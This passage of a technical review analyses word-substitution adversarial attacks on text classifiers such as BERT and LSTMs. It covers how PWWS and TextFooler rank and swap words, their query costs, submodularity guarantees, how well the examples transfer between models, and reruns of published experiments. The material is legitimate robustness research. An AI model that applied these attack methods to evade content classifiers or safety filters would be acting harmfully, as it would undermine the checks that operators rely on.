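During the ranking, PWWS picks a substitute for each word by testing each candidate as the only change to the original text. It then inserts the chosen substitutes in ranked order and checks the label after each one, but it doesn't check whether a substitute still helps once others are in place. As written, the algorithm would also insert substitutes that raise the true label's probability, though only after all the others. TextFooler would leave those words unchanged.

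### Counting the queries

Suppose a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ candidates. Since each word can also stay as it is, there are

$$(T+1)^W - 1$$

altered texts.

A full greedy search is much cheaper than trying them all. It tests every candidate at every position, keeps the best single swap, and then repeats the process with the words that remain. The first step takes $WT$ queries, the second $(W-1)T$, and so on. If the search has to change every word, the total is

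$$T\,\big(W + (W-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \frac{T\,W(W+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $W^2T$: doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the cost.

Ranking the words only once removes one factor of $W$ from the query count. TextFooler uses $W$ queries for deletions and then up to $T$ for each word it reaches, for a maximum of $W + WT$. PWWS uses $W$ queries for the unknown-token scores, $WT$ to test the synonyms and up to $W$ to check the label as it inserts them. Both totals are of order $WT$. The table leaves out the single query for the original text.

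| | 20 words, 10 candidates each | 200 words, 10 candidates each |
|---|---|---|
| All altered texts | about $7 \times 10^{20}$ | about $2 \times 10^{208}$ |
| Full greedy search, at most | 2,100 | 201,000 |
| PWWS, at most | 240 | 2,400 |
| TextFooler, at most | 220 | 2,200 |

PWWS and TextFooler have similar maximum query counts, but TextFooler uses fewer queries when an attack succeeds early. If the label of the 20-word text changes at the third word, TextFooler uses $20 + 3 \times 10 = 50$ queries. PWWS uses 223 because it tests all the synonyms before it makes the first swap. A full greedy search that needs three swaps uses $10 \times (20 + 19 + 18) = 570$ queries.

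Jin and colleagues' averages for attacks on BERT fit this calculation. They include results for a set of long news articles that the classifier had to label as real or fake.

| Dataset | Average words | Average queries | Queries per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 8 | 60 | 7.5 |
| MR | 20 | 166 | 8.3 |
| AG News | 43 | 357 | 8.3 |
| Yelp | 152 | 827 | 5.4 |
| IMDB | 215 | 1,134 | 5.3 |
| Fake news | 885 | 4,403 | 5.0 |

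IMDB texts are 10.75 times as long as MR texts, and attacking them takes 6.8 times as many queries. If the number of queries grew with the square of the length, it would be about 116 times as high, at over 19,000. Jin and colleagues call the relationship "almost linear", and if anything, queries grow slightly more slowly than length.

The figures are also far below the maximum. With 50 candidates for every word, TextFooler could need 1,020 queries for a 20-word review and 10,965 for a 215-word one. It used about 16% and 10% of those totals because it skips stop words, filters out many candidates and usually stops long before the end of the list. In the IMDB reviews it changed about 6% of the words, or roughly 13 per review. Excluding the 215 deletion queries, it made about 70 queries per changed word. Testing one word's candidates takes at most 50 queries, so TextFooler must also have tested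 candidates for words it left unchanged.

Stricter filtering can increase the number of queries. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check, the average number of queries fell from 166 to 131 on MR and from 1,134 to 884 on IMDB. The attack had more candidates to test per word, but it found a successful one sooner.

Yoo and colleagues measured the costs of the search methods with the same candidates and constraints for each. These are the average queries per successfully attacked text when the target was BERT and the candidates came from WordNet:

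| Dataset | Full greedy search | Deletion ranking | PWWS ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1,480 | 238 | 395 |
| MR | 69 | 40 | 71 |
| SNLI | 19 | 30 | 42 |

Ranking saves many queries on long reviews, but on SNLI it takes more queries than the full greedy search it is supposed to shorten, because Yoo and colleagues' strict constraints left few candidates. The number of permitted substitutes per word, $T$, was well below one on average. Ranking takes one query per word even for words that have no permitted substitute, whereas a full greedy search uses none on those words.

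PWWS used more queries than a full greedy search in 8 of the 15 comparisons. Some of its queries come from Yoo and colleagues' implementation, which tests each word's synonyms again on the current text when it swaps the word. But most come from the ranking, for which TextAttack's code submits one text per word and then one per synonym, as in the original method.

### When greedy choice is provably good

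A greedy search can miss the best combination of swaps. In *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) treated the attack as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker changes at most $m$ words to raise the score of some wrong label as far as possible. They proved that finding the best solution is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the text.

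The outlook is better if the swaps have diminishing returns. For a set $S$ of word positions, let $f(S)$ be the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in $S$. Adding a position never lowers $f$, because the attacker can leave that word alone. The function is submodular if, whenever $A$ is contained in $B$ and position $i$ is in neither,

$$f(A \cup \{i\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{i\}) - f(B).$$

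In other words, a swap gains at least as much when few other words have changed as when many have.

For functions of this kind, a classic result by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher from 1978 guarantees that greedy choice is never too far from the best. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $m$ positions and $S_t$ the greedy set after $t$ steps. Diminishing returns imply that the remaining gap is no larger than the sum of what each position in $S^*$ would add now. There are at most $m$ of these, and none adds more than the position that the greedy search picks next, so

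$$f(S^*) - f(S_t) \;\le\; \sum_{i \in S^*} \big[f(S_t \cup \{i\}) - f(S_t)\big] \;\le\; m\,\big[f(S_{t+1}) - f(S_t)\big].$$

Each step therefore closes at least $1/m$ of the remaining gap, so after $m$ steps the gap is at most $(1 - 1/m)^m$ of its original size. This is always below $1/e$, or about 37%, so the greedy search achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the possible gain.

Even with this guarantee, a greedy attack may fail where another would succeed. Suppose the function is submodular and the wrong label's probability starts at 0.10. If the best three swaps would raise it to 0.80, three greedy swaps must raise it to at least 0.54, which is enough to change the label when there are only two. If the best three would raise it to 0.60, the guarantee is only 0.42, which is too low to ensure the change.

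When each word has several candidate substitutes, computing $f(S)$ exactly requires trying all their combinations, including new substitutes for words already changed. In practice, attacks keep their earlier substitutes, so they only approximate the greedy search in the proof.

Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network without the final softmax. It applies each filter to every window of words, keeps only the filter's strongest response, and takes a weighted sum of these responses. The proof requires that the windows don't overlap, that the weights aren't negative, and that every permitted swap raises or preserves the response of every filter. If each word has one substitute, returns diminish because a swap helps only if it produces a response stronger than a filter's current maximum, which gets harder as other swaps raise that maximum.

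The other is a recurrent network whose state is a single number. The weights on the state and the output must be positive, and the activation function, which the network applies at each step, must rise more and more slowly as its input grows. Each swap then pushes the state towards a flatter part of the function's curve, where the next swap has less effect.

These conditions exclude the networks that PWWS and TextFooler attacked. Jin and colleagues' convolutional network had 300 filters, and a real synonym will raise the response of some and lower that of others. Their LSTM had 150 hidden units, but the conditions allow only one. The conditions also don't cover BERT, although Yoo and colleagues suggest, based on their experiments, that attacks on such models may be approximately submodular.

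The 63% guarantee also depends on leaving out the softmax. When a classifier is confident, the probability of the wrong label rises slowly at first and then faster. With two labels, suppose two swaps each shift the difference in raw scores by 2, from −3 to −1 and then to 1. The wrong label's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.27 and then to 0.73, so the second swap gains about twice as much as the first. A greedy search would make the same choices with or without the softmax, because a higher raw score always means a higher probability, but the guarantee applies only to the score.

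Lei and colleagues' own experiments suggest that changing one word at a time can miss many successful attacks. Their attack uses gradients to pick five words and then searches for a good combination of substitutes for them. With up to 20% of the words open to change, it fooled a convolutional network on 45.4% of news articles, against 28.4% for a greedy attack that changed one word at a time. The comparison probably overstates their method's advantage, because the network still had some random noise switched on during the attacks. As they point out, this makes it hard to distinguish the effect of a single swap from chance.

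### Why an order fixed in advance can fail

The 63% guarantee doesn't cover PWWS or TextFooler, even where its other conditions are met. Its proof requires each step to pick the position that adds most given the swaps already made, but both attacks rank positions once, on the original text, and keep that order.

In the simplified convolutional network, a fixed order can miss much of the possible gain. Suppose three words each have a substitute that raises the same filter's strongest response from 0 to 1.0, and two other words have substitutes that each raise a different filter's response from 0 to 0.9. All the weights are 1, and the attacker may change three words. A fixed order picks the three words that share a filter because each adds 1.0 on its own, but together they still add only 1.0. A search that re-scores the words after each swap picks one of those three and then the other two words,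 for a total of 2.8. The fixed order gets 36% of the possible gain, well below 63%. In general, diminishing returns guarantee a fixed order only $1/m$ of the best gain, and its first swap alone may provide that much.

PWWS would make both useless swaps. TextFooler would test candidates for the second and third words but leave both words unchanged, because no candidate lowers the true label's probability. This kind of redundancy makes TextFooler waste queries, but it doesn't add needless changes to the text.

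Swaps can also work against each other. Yang and colleagues point out that changing the three top-ranked words may fail to fool a classifier even though changing only the first and third would succeed. Here is an invented case with two labels, in which no other word has a substitute:

| Words changed | Probability of the true label |
|---|---|
| none | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
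| 1 and 2 | 0.68 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.45 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.55 |

Suppose both attacks rank the words 1, 2, 3. PWWS swaps them all in that order, which takes the probability to 0.65, then 0.68, then 0.55, so it fails. TextFooler skips word 2, because swapping it would raise the probability to 0.68, and succeeds by swapping word 3. But if swapping words 1 and 2 gave 0.60, TextFooler would accept the second swap, end at 0.55 and fail too. A full greedy search succeeds in both cases, because after swapping word 1 it compares words 2 and 3 and picks word 3, which lowers the probability more.

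Yang and colleagues' solution is a compromise between a fixed order and a full greedy search. Like PWWS, it chooses each word's substitute on the original text, which takes $WT$ queries. It then picks each swap by trying every remaining substitute on top of the swaps already made. This adds at most $W$ queries per step, compared with up to $WT$ for a full greedy search.

They compared this adaptive order with PWWS, using WordNet synonyms for both and allowing at most 20 changes per text. In all seven combinations of dataset and model, the adaptive order caused more misclassifications and changed fewer words. For an LSTM on AG News, the misclassification rate rose from 76.8% to 81.1%, while the average number of changed words fell from 7.7 to 6.0. The rate rose least on a set of questions from Yahoo Answers, from 67.3% to 67.9%.

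Without the limit of 20 changes, PWWS often caught up with the adaptive order. Against a word-based convolutional network on AG News, its success rate was 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for the adaptive order, but it changed 6.3 words on average instead of 4.8. In such cases, a poor order increases the number of changes more than it reduces the success rate. Against a character-based network on the same dataset, however, PWWS stayed at 75.5% even without the limit, while the adaptive order reached 80.7%.

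Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *PARSE*, measured how quickly a ranking goes out of date. They ranked the words of 500 texts by unknown-token score, deleted the least important word from each text and ranked the rest again. On average across three models, about 45% of the words in short film reviews and about 72% in Yelp reviews changed rank.

These percentages make the reordering look more severe than it is, because a word counts as moved even if it only swaps places with its neighbour, and a long review has many words with nearly equal scores. Zhan and colleagues found that the changes mostly occurred within short stretches of the ranking, about 3.5 words long in the film reviews and 9 to 12.5 in the Yelp reviews. Deleting the least important word is therefore unlikely to move the most important words to the bottom, though replacing an important word could disturb the order more.

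PARSE treats each unstable stretch as a group and searches for the best combination of substitutes within it. Against a convolutional network on Yelp, an attack using a fixed deletion ranking succeeded on 91.6% of texts with an average of 234 queries. A full greedy search succeeded on 96.4% with 3,327 queries, and the most thorough version of PARSE succeeded on 96.8% with 1,065.

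## The first attack experiments and their reruns

Ren and colleagues tested PWWS on IMDB, AG News and Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten topic categories. They generated 2,000 adversarial examples with PWWS and another 2,000 with each of four simpler attacks. They attacked small convolutional and recurrent networks, one of which read the text character by character, but did not attack BERT.

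| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | convolutional | 86.55% | 5.50% | 3.81% |
| IMDB | bidirectional LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.38% |
| AG News | convolutional | 90.56% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
| AG News | convolutional, character-based | 89.70% | 56.30% | 18.93% |
| Yahoo! Answers | convolutional | 96.01% | 57.71% | 25.43% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 35.10% |

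On IMDB, PWWS left almost no correct answers and changed only about a dozen words per review. On the two topic datasets, every network still classified more than half of the texts correctly. The attack success rates were 94% and 98% on IMDB, compared with 37% to 42% on the topic datasets. The replacement rates on the topic datasets may be high partly because a failed PWWS attack uses every substitute it has, and the published rates appear to include failed attacks.

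Some rows seem to be based on far fewer than 2,000 texts. For the word-based convolutional network on AG News and Yahoo! Answers, all ten after-attack accuracies that Ren and colleagues list (two datasets, five attacks) correspond to a whole number of texts out of 201. For example, 114 out of 201 is 56.72%. A sample of 201 has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven percentage points, too small to explain the contrast with IMDB.

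In the same paper, Ren and colleagues also reported the networks' accuracy on 100 texts per network that they had picked for a study with human readers. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first set. The convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 99% to 22%, rather than to the 5.5% in the first set, and the character-based network's accuracy on AG News fell only from 81% to 69%. Ren and colleagues do not explain the difference.

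### Why the topic datasets held up better

Ren and colleagues remark that PWWS was less effective with many labels than with two, but don't say why. One likely reason is that PWWS measures only how far the true label's probability falls, not which other label's probability rises. A true label at 0.40 is no longer the top prediction when there are two labels, but it still is when there are four and the other three have 0.20 each. Swaps that push a text towards different wrong labels can therefore be less effective than swaps that all push it towards the same one.

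The vocabulary probably matters too. A sports report names teams, players and scores, many of which have no synonym in WordNet, and each of them points to the same topic. Film reviews are easier to attack. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, replacing "funny" with "laughable" turned a positive prediction negative. In another, the only change was to put a 7 into the sentence "i gave this movie 1/10", and the prediction went from negative to positive. That swap presumably comes from the PWWS rule for named entities, and it changes the reviewer's rating of the film.

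Later experiments agree that topic classifiers are harder to attack than sentiment classifiers, but disagree on how much harder. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) let PWWS change at most 30% of the words in a text. It fooled their convolutional networks on 76.1% of AG News texts and 93.5% of short film reviews, and their LSTMs on 64.1% and 95.2%. Even with the limit, 76.1% is about twice the success rate that Ren and colleagues' accuracies imply for convolutional networks on AG News. The 56% accuracy that remained after the attack in the original experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well news classifiers resist PWWS.

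### TextFooler against three families of models

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test texts per dataset. For sentiment and topics they used a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. For entailment they replaced the first two with InferSent and ESIM, recurrent networks designed for sentence pairs. These are the results for BERT, with success rates calculated from the accuracies:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
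|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched) | 85.1% | 9.6% | 88.7% | 15.2% | 78 |

BERT's 4% accuracy on SNLI under attack is far below the 33% that random guessing would give with three labels. The attack tries dozens of versions of each pair, and the pair counts as an error if BERT mislabels any one of them, so the low score doesn't mean that BERT is worse at the task than random guessing.

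TextFooler reduced the two older networks' accuracy to near zero on film reviews, Yelp and AG News, where it was never above 3.8%. The convolutional network misclassified every IMDB review after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words. BERT's accuracy on the same datasets was between 6.6% and 13.6%, which is too high to call near zero. Jin and colleagues say in their introduction that accuracy fell "below 10%" for almost all models and tasks, but on the five classification datasets BERT fell that far only on Yelp.

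BERT also took more effort to attack. On IMDB, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words and made 1,134 queries per review against BERT, compared with 3.5% and 524 against the convolutional network. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT and related models spread their attention over more words of a text than older networks do, which would make a few swaps less effective. BERT's advantage largely disappears on entailment. Its accuracy on SNLI after the attack was 4.0%, between InferSent's 3.5% and ESIM's 5.1%, although it was the most accurate of the three beforehand.

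The AG News result shows that a topic classifier can lose nearly all its accuracy to synonym swaps if the attack has enough synonyms to choose from. The attack had to change more than nine words in an average 43-word item. Jin and colleagues also scored how similar the altered texts were to the originals, but the score mostly tracks the share of words changed, which accounts for 94% of the variation in average similarity across their classification experiments and 97% across their entailment experiments.

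TextFooler outperformed earlier attacks. Against an LSTM on IMDB, it succeeded on 99.7% of reviews and changed 5.1% of the words. TextBugger succeeded on 86.7% and changed 6.9%, while an attack based on a genetic algorithm succeeded on 97.0% but changed 14.7%. The attacks also differ in their candidate sets and constraints, so these results do not compare their search methods alone.

### The fake-news exception

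All three classifiers were most accurate under attack when labeling news articles as real or fake, with accuracies of 15.9% to 19.3%. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler could easily make the classifier label a real article as fake, but that making it label a fake article as real was much harder. They call this "in line with intuition" but don't give separate figures for real and fake articles.

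Another explanation is that the models had probably learned some giveaway in this particular collection, such as phrases typical of certain websites. All three, even the simple convolutional one, scored 99.9% on this test set before the attack, and telling true reports from false ones is not that easy. Synonym swaps can't remove the giveaway if fake articles repeat it many times or if it has no close neighbours among the embeddings. To make a real article look fake, the swaps only have to introduce a few suspicious-looking words.

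The baseline figures are also inconsistent. An accuracy of 99.9% on about 2,000 test articles means two or three errors, but the LSTM's accuracy before the attack was 94.0% on the 1,000 articles chosen for it, which means 60 errors. The model or the way it read the articles must have differed between the two measurements.

### Do the examples fool other models?

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker never queried. If transfer were reliable, an attacker could prepare texts on a private model and submit only the finished versions. Query limits would then offer little protection.

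Jin and colleagues tested the IMDB and SNLI texts that had fooled one model on the other two. On IMDB, the other models still classified 75% to 90% of the altered reviews correctly. BERT scored 90.2% on the reviews altered to fool the convolutional network, about the same as its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Accuracy was lower on SNLI, between 49% and 68%. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports a similar pattern for two other word-swap attacks. BERT correctly classified 77% to 81% of the IMDB reviews altered to fool an LSTM, but only 59% to 61% of the SNLI pairs.

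The stronger transfer on SNLI may not reflect a shared weakness. Jin and colleagues point out that a swap can change the correct label of an entailment pair. If the premise mentions a kid running and "kid" becomes "girl" in the hypothesis, the correct label changes from entailment to neutral. A second model that predicts neutral would be right but would still count as fooled.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that examples made against BERT, the most accurate model, transfer best. Their figures support this in only one of the four cases where the comparison is possible. In one of the other three, the convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT but only 74.9% of those altered to fool the LSTM.

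Yuan and colleagues measured how well PWWS examples transferred among 63 models. On AG News, examples made against LSTMs and convolutional networks fooled BERT-type models 17% to 19% of the time. The rate was about 35% in the other direction, and only 45% even from one LSTM to another. How a model splits text into units (characters, word pieces or whole words) affected transfer more than its architecture, embeddings or depth.

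This is partly because both attacks stop as soon as the label changes. The finished text is often only just across the first model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary is in a slightly different place. Ren and colleagues' transfer tests fit this explanation, since PWWS examples transferred slightly worse than those of rival attacks when each attack stopped at its first success, but clearly better when all of them replaced 10% of the words.

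Attackers who aim for transfer can do much better. Yuan and colleagues averaged the outputs of six models, recorded which synonym swaps changed the result most for each label, and compiled the swaps into a fixed list of rules. Applying the rules requires no queries to the target model. On AG News they flipped 69.0% of the models' correct predictions on average, against 69.1% for PWWS, which used about 176 queries per text. Against BERT, the rules matched PWWS on AG News (33.0% against 33.2%) but did worse on short film reviews (58.3% against 78.5%). On SNLI they came within about two points of TextFooler on three models that had not been used to make them. The rules probably alter more of the text, because they keep replacing words up to the 30% limit, whereas PWWS and TextFooler stop early. Still, if a fixed list does about as well as a search tailored to each text, many of the weaknesses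 must come from particular words rather than from how one model processes one sentence.

*SEP-Attack* (2026), which was designed for transfer, achieved success rates close to 100% on IMDB against BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. Transfer in the 2019 experiments was modest because of the attacks they used, and other attacks can exceed it.

### Reruns on BERT

TextFooler's results have proved easy to reproduce. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned their own BERT and attacked 1,000 texts each from AG News and Yelp. They used TextAttack's versions of the attacks and only included Yelp reviews shorter than 80 words. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the AG News texts and 90.5% of the Yelp reviews, close to the 86.7% and 93.2% in the original experiment. PWWS succeeded on 65.0% and 92.2%,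 respectively. Hauser and colleagues accept that the labels changed but dispute what these rates mean.

In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, PWWS had a success rate of 33.2% against BERT on AG News, about half the rate given above. They let the attack change at most 30% of the words, which probably accounts for much of the gap because AG News texts need many swaps. Success rates for PWWS on BERT are therefore hard to interpret without the attack settings.

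Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, attacked BERT on entire test sets instead of samples. These are their results for ordinary fine-tuning, before they added any defence:

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy before | After TextFooler | After PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film-review sentences | 92.1% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| MR | sentiment of film-review snippets | 85.6% | 5.4% | 13.2% |
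| CR | sentiment of customer reviews | 92.3% | 4.0% | 10.6% |
| SUBJ | subjective or objective sentence | 97.4% | 25.3% | 42.0% |
| MRPC | whether two sentences are paraphrases | 84.4% | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| SICK | entailment | 86.9% | 20.8% | 25.1% |

TextFooler was more effective than PWWS on all six datasets, though Hauser and colleagues found PWWS slightly more effective on Yelp. On MR, TextFooler reduced accuracy to 5.4%, about half of the 11.5% in the original experiment, probably because TextAttack's version skips the sentence-similarity check on many of these short texts. When Jin and colleagues switched the check off in their own code, BERT's accuracy on MR fell to 6.2%.

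Newer models of the same type did little better. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, ran TextFooler on BERT and two successors, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. All three ended below 10% on SST-2, MR and MRPC. DeBERTa was the most accurate on ordinary film-review snippets, at 90.7%, and still fell to 9.9%. (Both 2025 papers come from overlapping teams, and their MRPC figures for BERT are identical, so they aren't fully independent.)

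The same experiments include clear exceptions. On SciTail, an entailment dataset, the three models kept 43% to 47%. On two sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, TextFooler changed fewer than one in five of RoBERTa's correct answers. It made only 12 to 16 queries per question, so it evidently had few permitted swaps to try.

A shortage of swaps doesn't explain the SciTail result, because attacking another model in the same study took about as many queries per text on SciTail as on film reviews. Perhaps swaps can break the link between two sentences much more easily than they can create one, so pairs without entailment survive the attack. But paraphrase detection has the same asymmetry, and MRPC had the lowest accuracy of all. Wang and colleagues suggest that more complex relations of meaning in a dataset spread out an attack's effect, but MRPC doesn't fit that explanation well either.

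### What a changed label proves

A successful attack is a proof by example. The altered text satisfies the attack's rules, the model gets it wrong, and anyone can check this by submitting it again. A failed attack proves much less, because a greedy search may have missed a combination that works. If $A$ is the after-attack accuracy and $R$ is the share of texts that the model would classify correctly in every version the rules allow, then

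$$R \le A .$$

BERT's 11.5% on MR is thus an upper limit. Under the same rules, a more thorough search could only push it lower.

The proof holds only for the rules as the code applies them, and there is reason to doubt that those rules preserve meaning. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still uses both attacks as standard tests, and in one of its altered texts "fraud squad chief" had become "hoax battalion leiter". It uses a network trained to spot words that don't belong in their context to find the five most suspicious words in each text, then hides them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. On AG News, this caught 97.5% of TextFooler's examples and 98.1% of those from PWWS, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary texts.

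A success rate also doesn't show which part of an attack produced it. TextFooler's 20-point lead over PWWS in Hauser and colleagues' AG News test could come from its ranking, but the two attacks also use different candidate sets, and TextFooler tests its candidates on the text with earlier swaps already made. Separating these effects requires experiments that change one part and hold the others fixed.

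## Experiments that isolate the effect of the ranking

Replacing the ranking with a random order is the most direct way to measure what it contributes. Jin and colleagues did this for TextFooler with BERT as the target, keeping the replacement step and the perturbed-word rate the same. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies they reported.

| Dataset | Words changed | Accuracy before | After, ranked order | After, random order | Success, ranked | Success, random |
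|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 16.7% | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 86.6% | 20.6% |
| AG News | 22.0% | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 86.7% | 14.2% |
| SNLI | 18.5% | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 95.5% | 33.8% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the attack becomes ineffective without the ranking. This holds when the number of changes is limited. Suppose a review has ten replaceable words, and its label changes once the attack has swapped two particular ones. A perfect ranking needs two swaps. If the attack is limited to three swaps, a random order includes both words with a probability of 3/10 × 2/9, or 6.7%. Without a limit, a random order always reaches both words, after 7.3 swaps on average, so the ranking reduces the number of swaps but doesn't change whether the attack succeeds.

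In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test but let the number of changes vary. Their attack takes its candidates from BERT's own predictions for each position in the text. On MultiNLI, it reduced the target's accuracy from 85.1% to 7.9% when it started with the most important words, to 20.2% in random order and to 27.2% when it started with the least important. Even in reverse order, the attack changed 68% of the correct answers, but it had to alter 15.0% of the words, compared with 12.2% in random order and 8.8% in ranked order.

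The ranking mattered more in an attack on named-entity recognition, the task of marking names in a text. In *Breaking BERT* (2021), the share of fully successful attacks fell from 37.3% to 9.5% when the attack chose words in random order instead of by rank. The share of words changed also fell, from 13.8% to 6.9%, but this doesn't show that random order needs fewer changes. The average may cover only successful attacks, which would leave out sentences that needed more changes and on which only the ranked attack succeeded.

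### Reading order, saliency order and PWWS

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two attacks that choose substitutes by the same formula but go through the words in a different order. One follows reading order, from the start of the text to the end, and the other follows saliency. A further attack picks its synonyms at random. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Dataset and network | Random synonyms | Reading order | Saliency order | PWWS |
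|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 45.36% | 10.00% | 9.64% | 5.50% |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 37.79% | 3.57% | 3.93% | 2.00% |
| AG News, convolutional | 74.13% | 60.70% | 59.70% | 56.72% |
| AG News, character-based | 67.80% | 58.50% | 62.45% | 56.30% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 82.09% | 69.15% | 66.67% | 57.71% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 74.50% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 53.00% |

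Saliency order did better than reading order in three cases, worse in two and equally well in one, so ranking words by saliency alone barely helped in these cases. Ranking by the PWWS score, which depends mainly on the effect of each word's best synonym, did best in all six.

Choosing a good synonym mattered more than choosing a good order. In every row, switching from random synonyms to well-chosen ones in reading order lowered accuracy more than switching from reading order to PWWS's ranking did. On IMDB, the first change lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 35 points and the second by less than 5.

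The better order did greatly reduce the number of words replaced in that case. PWWS replaced 3.81% of the words, compared with 15.06% in reading order and 14.38% in saliency order. The reduction was smaller in other tests. Against the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, for instance, the figures were 35.10% for PWWS and 37.14% for reading order.

None of these attacks limits the number of changes, and by the published formula they choose each word's substitute using the original text. Every order therefore leads to the same fully altered text, and if the classifier mislabels that text, every order succeeds. The order can affect success only on texts where some of the swaps change the label but the complete set does not. PWWS has an advantage on these texts because it makes all the helpful swaps before any harmful ones, whereas reading order mixes them.

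PWWS's lead may also come partly from its candidate words. Ren and colleagues say that the simpler attacks used WordNet synonyms, but they don't say whether those attacks could also swap names, as PWWS can.

### Random order without a limit on changes

Yoo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every search method the same candidates and constraints. They attacked 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR. They set no limit on queries and allowed each word to change at most once. The candidates came from the counter-fitted embeddings, from WordNet or from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. Each cell gives the success rate in deletion order, then in random order.

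| Target | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 33.7% / 29.9% | 54.3% / 53.9% | 91.9% / 72.3% |
| BERT, MR | 17.0% / 17.6% | 54.0% / 53.4% | 53.6% / 48.8% |
| BERT, SNLI | 18.5% / 18.3% | 46.7% / 46.2% | 84.8% / 82.6% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 49.1% / 47.4% | 75.3% / 74.6% | 95.2% / 88.3% |
| LSTM, MR | 36.2% / 34.4% | 72.0% / 71.8% | 80.2% / 68.0% |

With WordNet candidates, deletion order never gained more than 0.7 points over random order. With HowNet candidates, it gained between 2.2 and 19.6 points.

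When few words have a permitted substitute, an attack soon tries nearly all the swaps, whatever order it takes the words in. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Search for a Search Method* that the average word has only 0.72 neighbours in the counter-fitted embeddings at the similarity threshold Yoo and colleagues used.

HowNet offers far more substitutes, but that alone doesn't explain why order matters there. All three settings also require the altered text as a whole to stay similar to the original, which probably limits the number of swaps indirectly. Each swap uses up some of the permitted difference, so if a random order changes unimportant words first, too little may remain for the important ones.

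Another result from Berger and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed all the constraints, so the attack could replace each word with any of its 50 nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Against BERT on MR, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of texts with random order and 99.8% with deletion order. With many candidates and no limit on changes, the order hardly affected success, although rates this close to 100% leave little room for a difference to appear.

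The attack still changed more words in random order (20.2%) than in deletion order (16.4%), or about four words instead of three in a 20-word review. This difference is surprisingly small compared with TextFooler's ablation, in which success on the same dataset fell from 86.6% to 20.6%. If random order needs only one extra swap on average, a limit of about three swaps should still let many attacks succeed.

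Jin and colleagues don't explain how they kept the perturbed-word rate equal. If they drew a fixed number of words per text, some of those words may have had no permitted substitute, which would have weakened the random attack further. They also kept TextFooler's similarity checks, whereas Berger and colleagues had removed theirs. The ablation is good evidence that order matters when the number of changed words is limited, but the size of the drop probably depends on these details.

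With the constraints removed, an attacker needs neither the ranking nor a careful choice of substitutes. Berger and colleagues tested an attack that goes through the text repeatedly, tries random neighbours and keeps any that lower the classifier's confidence in the true label. It succeeded on 98.7% of the MR texts with about 16 queries each, compared with 148 for deletion order, but it changed 37.5% of the words.

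### Fewer changes and fewer queries

Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT on Yelp show what each order costs and saves.

| Candidates | Order | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | random | 29.9% | 8.18% | 61 |
| Embeddings | deletion | 33.7% | 6.85% | 189 |
| Embeddings | PWWS | 35.3% | 4.36% | 259 |
| Embeddings | full greedy | 39.5% | 3.41% | 810 |
| HowNet | random | 72.3% | 7.46% | 279 |
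| HowNet | deletion | 91.9% | 5.10% | 364 |
| HowNet | PWWS | 95.1% | 3.11% | 1,300 |
| HowNet | full greedy | 93.2% | 2.52% | 3,668 |

The figures for words changed cover only texts that every search method attacked successfully, so they aren't distorted by some methods succeeding on harder texts than others. Each method's query average covers all the texts that method attacked successfully.

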